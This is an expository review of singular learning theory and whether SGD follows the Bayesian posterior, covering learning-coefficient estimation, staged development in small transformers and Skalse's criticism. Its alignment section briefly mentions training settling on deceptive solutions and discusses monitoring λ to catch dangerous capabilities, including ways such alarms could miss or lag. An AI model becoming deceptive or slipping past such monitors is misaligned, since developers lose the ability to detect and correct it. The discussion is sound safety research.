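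The loss x₁⁶x₂², for example, is zero on two crossing lines, with λ equal to 1/2 on the line x₂ = 0 and 1/6 on the line x₁ = 0. If a process starts on the line x₂ = 0, noise keeps knocking it off. The slope pushes it back, and also slightly towards the crossing, where the valley is wider. At a distance r from the crossing, the average pull towards it is proportional to 1/r, so it grows without limit as the process approaches. The process reaches the crossing and then stays on the flatter line, x₁ = 0.

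Corlouer and Macé saw a similar zigzag in their second landscape, but SGD's noise fades near the origin there, so the pull shrinks as r³ and a run stalls as it nears the most degenerate point. If only the noise were changed, to be equal in all directions, the pull would grow as 1/r and the run would speed up.

Larsson's methods do not yet cover noise shaped like the Hessian, a case he considers particularly interesting. He also leaves open whether the process converges to his candidate. His proofs require the loss to be analytic (equal to a power series around every point), which rules out ReLU networks.

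### Whether the noise lasts, and whether training does

The disagreement is therefore about whether noise persists in degenerate directions and, if only a weak effect survives, whether training is long enough for it to matter. Mandt and colleagues assume that the noise persists, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker's theory substitutes noise that persists. Larsson's result is about an algorithm that adds such noise artificially. For plain SGD, the more direct evidence comes from Corlouer and Macé, Chen and colleagues, and one further result that supports the opposite conclusion.

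In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved that SGD noise can move parameters systematically along a degenerate direction if the direction comes from a certain kind of symmetry. This can happen even with no noise along the valley, because valleys can bend. Suppose a model predicts uvx, with two parameters u and v, and the correct output is x plus random noise with variance 1. Every point on the curve uv = 1 fits equally well, so this curve is the valley floor. At any such point, each batch moves the parameters straight across the curve, but because the curve bends, the step leaves a small displacement along it. Each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²g², where η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the batch loss with respect to the product uv. The parameters therefore drift towards the point where u and v are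 equal in size, where the valley is widest.

At a learning rate of 0.01 with batches of 20, u² − v² takes about 140,000 steps to halve, which is too slow to notice in the 5,000 steps of Corlouer and Macé's two-dimensional runs. Chen and colleagues trained their image networks for between 100,000 and a million steps. That would be long enough if the rates were comparable, but a model with two parameters can't establish that they are. The drift speeds up with the square of the learning rate. It stops if the network fits every training example exactly, because g is then zero on every batch.

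This drift doesn't show that SGD follows the posterior either. λ is 1/2 everywhere on the curve, so SLT gives no reason to expect the posterior to favor the point where the run ends up. The example does show that a direction can be sticky over thousands of steps but not over hundreds of thousands. Weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step, can also move a run along a flat valley without any noise.

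### Opposing staircases

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to mathematicians dated 13 September, calls it "a central open question" whether the geometry of SLT predicts what gradient descent selects. He proposes starting with deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row and are simple enough to solve exactly. Like Larsson and like Hennick and De Baerdemacker, he does not cite Corlouer and Macé.

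If its weights start small, such a network learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first, so its loss falls in steps. On each long plateau, the network sits near a saddle point where it has learned only the strongest few patterns. The loss then drops suddenly when the network learns the next one. Levine's problem, "Opposing staircases", is to prove or refute that the learning coefficient λ rises as the loss falls. A Bayesian learner can behave this way as data accumulates, because a better fit increasingly outweighs the penalty for a higher λ. The problem is whether training time has the same effect on gradient descent.

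The first obstacle is that λ has no standard definition at a saddle. Some nearby settings have a lower loss than the saddle, so the volume of settings at most ε above it doesn't shrink to zero as ε does. Levine suggests counting only the settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and using the exponent of that volume.

This candidate has a problem even in the smallest possible case, a network that learns a slope s as the product of two numbers a and b, with loss ½(s − ab)². Near the saddle at a = b = 0, the loss differs from its value there by about s·ab. The volume where this difference is below ε shrinks like ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the minimum, where ab = s, λ is 1/2. This measure decreases in the final step instead of increasing, so either the monotone picture fails here or the problem needs a different measure.

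Levine poses the problem for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise. A solution would connect SLT to the order in which networks learn, but it would not show whether SGD's noise can move the parameters along a flat valley of the loss.

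## What Corlouer thinks the theory could offer alignment

Corlouer has written very little about what SLT could do for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. In the post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, he and Macé call the theory's applications to training dynamics "promising" and cite two results from developmental interpretability. They also write that a theory of deep learning inspired by SLT is still lacking. They end their list of future work by saying it "seems exciting" to understand how degeneracies relate to circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. They set out no alignment agenda, and in his CV, Corlouer (2025) describes the post only as about the relevance of Bayesian statistics to predicting SGD.

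### The case other researchers make

The fuller case comes mainly from Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation that began with SLT and developmental interpretability, and from the mathematician Daniel Murfet. *SLT for AI safety* (2025), which draws on a position paper that Hoogland and Murfet helped write, begins by noting that developers align models mostly by choosing training data, such as example answers, human preferences or written principles. This can go wrong because two models that behave alike in training may behave differently elsewhere, or because training may settle on an unintended solution, such as one that involves deception.

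The proposed remedy depends on three hypotheses: patterns in the data shape the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the order in which structures form during training, and that development shapes the algorithm the network ends up with. If researchers could work backwards through these steps, they could infer a network's algorithm from the geometry of the loss landscape around it, and choose data that lead to the algorithms they want. *SLT for AI safety* acknowledges that this alone would not guarantee safety.

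Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* describes a more immediate use. By detecting when structures form, researchers could predict when dangerous capabilities will emerge and intervene before deceptiveness or misaligned values take hold. Developers would monitor the learning coefficient λ during training and treat a change in it as a sign that a structure had formed, which they would then have to identify.

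### How to estimate λ in a network

Nobody can directly measure the volume of low-loss settings around a network with millions of parameters. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate λ by taking a random walk near the trained network instead. They use SGLD, the method that adds equal noise in every direction, together with a pull back towards the starting point. With n training examples, the estimate is

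λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss on the walk − loss at the trained network).

The walk behaves like a physical system at temperature T = (log n)/n. At this temperature, the loss averages T/2 above its minimum in a valley shaped like w², and T/4 above it in one shaped like w⁴. Dividing by T gives the correct values of λ, 1/2 and 1/4. A completely flat direction adds nothing to λ. With a million examples, 1/T is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72 for λ.

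Lau and colleagues found the estimates accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true value is known from theory. They also trained the image network ResNet18 with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower λ and better accuracy on new images, even though most of the training losses fell to about zero. The Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on any of these settings, so the differences in λ came from SGD.

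SGLD's added noise doesn't fade in flat directions, so SGLD can explore directions in which SGD would stop. The stickiness Corlouer and Macé observed in SGD is therefore not an objection to this method.

### Six features in two dimensions

The first result Corlouer and Macé cite is from *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), by Chen, Lau and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied stochastic collapse. Edmund Lau also gave Corlouer feedback on his experiments.

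Their network receives six numbers, only one of which is above zero at a time. It compresses them into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six from those two. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The network assigns each input an arrow in a plane, and at many of the critical points the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and leaves out the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

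| Arrangement | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon, with a constant guess for the sixth input | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The hexagon fixes three parameters that the plain pentagon leaves free, two for the extra arrow and one for its bias (a constant added to the output). Each adds 1/2 to λ. SLT predicts that the posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen, Lau and colleagues sampled from the posterior and found that the switch happened between 600 and 700.

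They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a square arrangement. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the arrangements they had classified, and the estimated λ rose with each drop. This is the "opposing staircases" pattern that Levine wants mathematicians to prove or refute for deep linear networks.

But Chen, Lau and colleagues never saw SGD make the most distinctive switch in the posterior, from pentagon to hexagon. The runs that left the plain pentagon moved to the pentagon with a constant guess. This arrangement has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss, so the two main terms of the free energy favour the hexagon at any amount of data. They note that a switch in the posterior may have no counterpart in training if the two regions are far apart or a high barrier separates them. They propose only the converse, that every transition in training has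 a Bayesian transition behind it. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the transitions they recorded.

The shared plateaus are weaker evidence that SGD is Bayesian than they might seem. Gradient descent slows near critical points because the slope is small there, so training could pause at the same places as the posterior for a different reason.

### Stages in two small transformers

Corlouer and Macé's second example is *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), in which Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained two networks. Corlouer and Macé describe it as a study of one two-layer transformer. One network was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other, with about 50,000, had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input and apply it to a new case. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated λ throughout training, marked a stage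 boundary wherever the estimate briefly levelled off, and looked for what had changed in each stage.

| Stage | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 0–900: predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the current token alone | Steps 0–1,000: learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
| 2 | To 6,500: learns common short phrases | To 40,000: learns to use the examples |
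| 3 | To 8,500: forms the first part of a circuit for continuing repeated text | To 126,000: gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| 4 | To 17,000: completes that circuit | To 320,000: continues to get worse on them |
| 5 | No significant change found | No significant change found |

The third and fourth stages of the regression model come closest to what the safety case requires. The network kept improving on typical inputs while becoming less reliable on unusual ones, so the ordinary loss did not show the decline. The estimated λ fell sharply over the same period, as many weights in the network's normalization layers went to zero.

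Despite the word "drives" in their title, Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal link between λ and these changes to future work. They expect only large changes, such as learning to use examples in the input, to produce separate stages, so a narrow but dangerous capability could form without one. A warning could also come too late, since the first parts of the language model's repetition circuit began to form in stage 2, before its outputs measurably changed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the evidence for λ is still largely retrospective, and nobody has yet shown that λ can predict a transition.

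### Larger models and less certain measurements

Researchers have since applied λ and related measures to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. They had no independently identified circuits at that scale to check the results against. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) supplied such a circuit in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, and so tested the connection between degeneracies and circuits that Corlouer and Macé had called exciting.

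They studied Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 saved checkpoints from its training. They identified a five-stage circuit for matching brackets by altering or removing components and observing the effect on predictions. They then measured the geometry around each of the model's 144 components. When the curvature around a component changed between checkpoints, the model's dependence on that component tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51.

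This only partly supports SLT. Much of the correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, and the measure used was ordinary curvature, which researchers can compute without SLT. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to individual components but did not track the growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

Ji and colleagues also found a serious problem with the usual estimator at this scale. With standard settings, the random walk moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it left the neighbourhood of the trained network. A pull towards the trained weights strong enough to prevent this overwhelmed the signal from the loss. They avoided the problem by sampling only where the predictions stayed the same.

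Monitoring a network during training adds another difficulty, because the estimator assumes that the walk starts at a minimum. If the network is still on a slope, the walk can drift downhill and the estimate of λ can come out negative. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) used a method based on how much the loss varies along the walk, which needs no starting loss. Random differences between batches add to this variation, and they accounted for an estimated 77.5% of it at epoch 40 (after 40 passes through the data) in five small networks trained on handwritten digits. After Cai subtracted them, the measure fell and then rose again in all five networks. The uncorrected measure kept falling from epoch 40 to epoch 100, so an alarm based on it would have missed the rise.

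### Describing a solution and predicting it

A reliable estimate of λ would describe the landscape around a network whether or not SGD is Bayesian. In Corlouer and Macé's third experiment, for example, an accurate estimator would give the true λ of the minimum where runs got stuck, even though SLT favours the other one.

Predicting the outcome of training is harder. A developer might choose training data based on which solution the posterior favours, but SGD may get stuck at a different one before reaching it. The alignment half of the Timaeus case, unlike the interpretability half, therefore needs an account of which solutions SGD can reach. Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to provide one.

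Corlouer and Macé suggest a way to connect the two. If researchers had a good model of how SGD runs are distributed, they could sample from that distribution to probe the loss landscape around a degenerate point. Unlike SGLD, such a sampler would slow down or stop in the same flat directions as SGD, so it could show which parts of a low-loss region training can reach.

### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, who has worked on why neural networks generalize, objects to a different part of the theory, arguing in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that SLT does not explain why networks do well on new data. A large network can fit even randomly labelled images, so it could also fit real data in many ways that generalize badly. Training must somehow favour simple functions. SLT shows that the posterior favours parameters with low λ, but Skalse points out that these need not represent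 simple functions.

Skalse's example is a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials up to degree four. He claims that λ is lower for a complicated polynomial than for the simplest one that fits. Murfet replied that he wasn't sure this was true of the example. From Skalse's description, λ appears to be 5/2 for both the zero function and x⁴, since fixing each of the five coefficients adds 1/2. But Murfet agreed that one can build models with the property Skalse wants. One such model has a single parameter θ and predicts (1 + θ³)x. Its λ is 1/6 for the function x and 1/2 for the zero function, so the posterior puts more weight on x, the more complicated of the two.

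Murfet answered that λ measures how hard it is to represent something with a given model's parameters, and was never meant to measure the complexity of a function itself, such as the length of the shortest program that computes it. This is a fair account of λ, but in giving it Murfet concedes Skalse's main point, that to explain generalization SLT also needs the assumption that low λ goes with simple functions in real networks. Skalse thinks this assumption is probably true, but that it makes the rest of SLT's machinery unnecessary. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, also replied in a comment that SLT addresses a different question from Skalse's, and that Skalse's alternative could itself count as part of SLT.

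Skalse also objects that SLT's main results hold in the limit of infinite data, where older theories already explain generalization. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes the related point that with finite data, the error in SLT's approximation could grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Neither objection rules out using λ to study training, and Skalse himself thinks SLT may help explain sudden changes such as grokking.

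Skalse dismisses the objection that networks learn by gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating, because he considers the two similar in practice. His own explanation of generalization depends on that similarity. He argues that far more parameter settings represent simple functions than complex ones, and that SGD picks roughly at random among the settings that fit the data. In Corlouer and Macé's runs, where SGD stopped depended on where it started and where the noise faded, so the choice was not random. If the same thing happens on a large scale in real networks, it is a problem for Skalse's explanation as well as SLT's.
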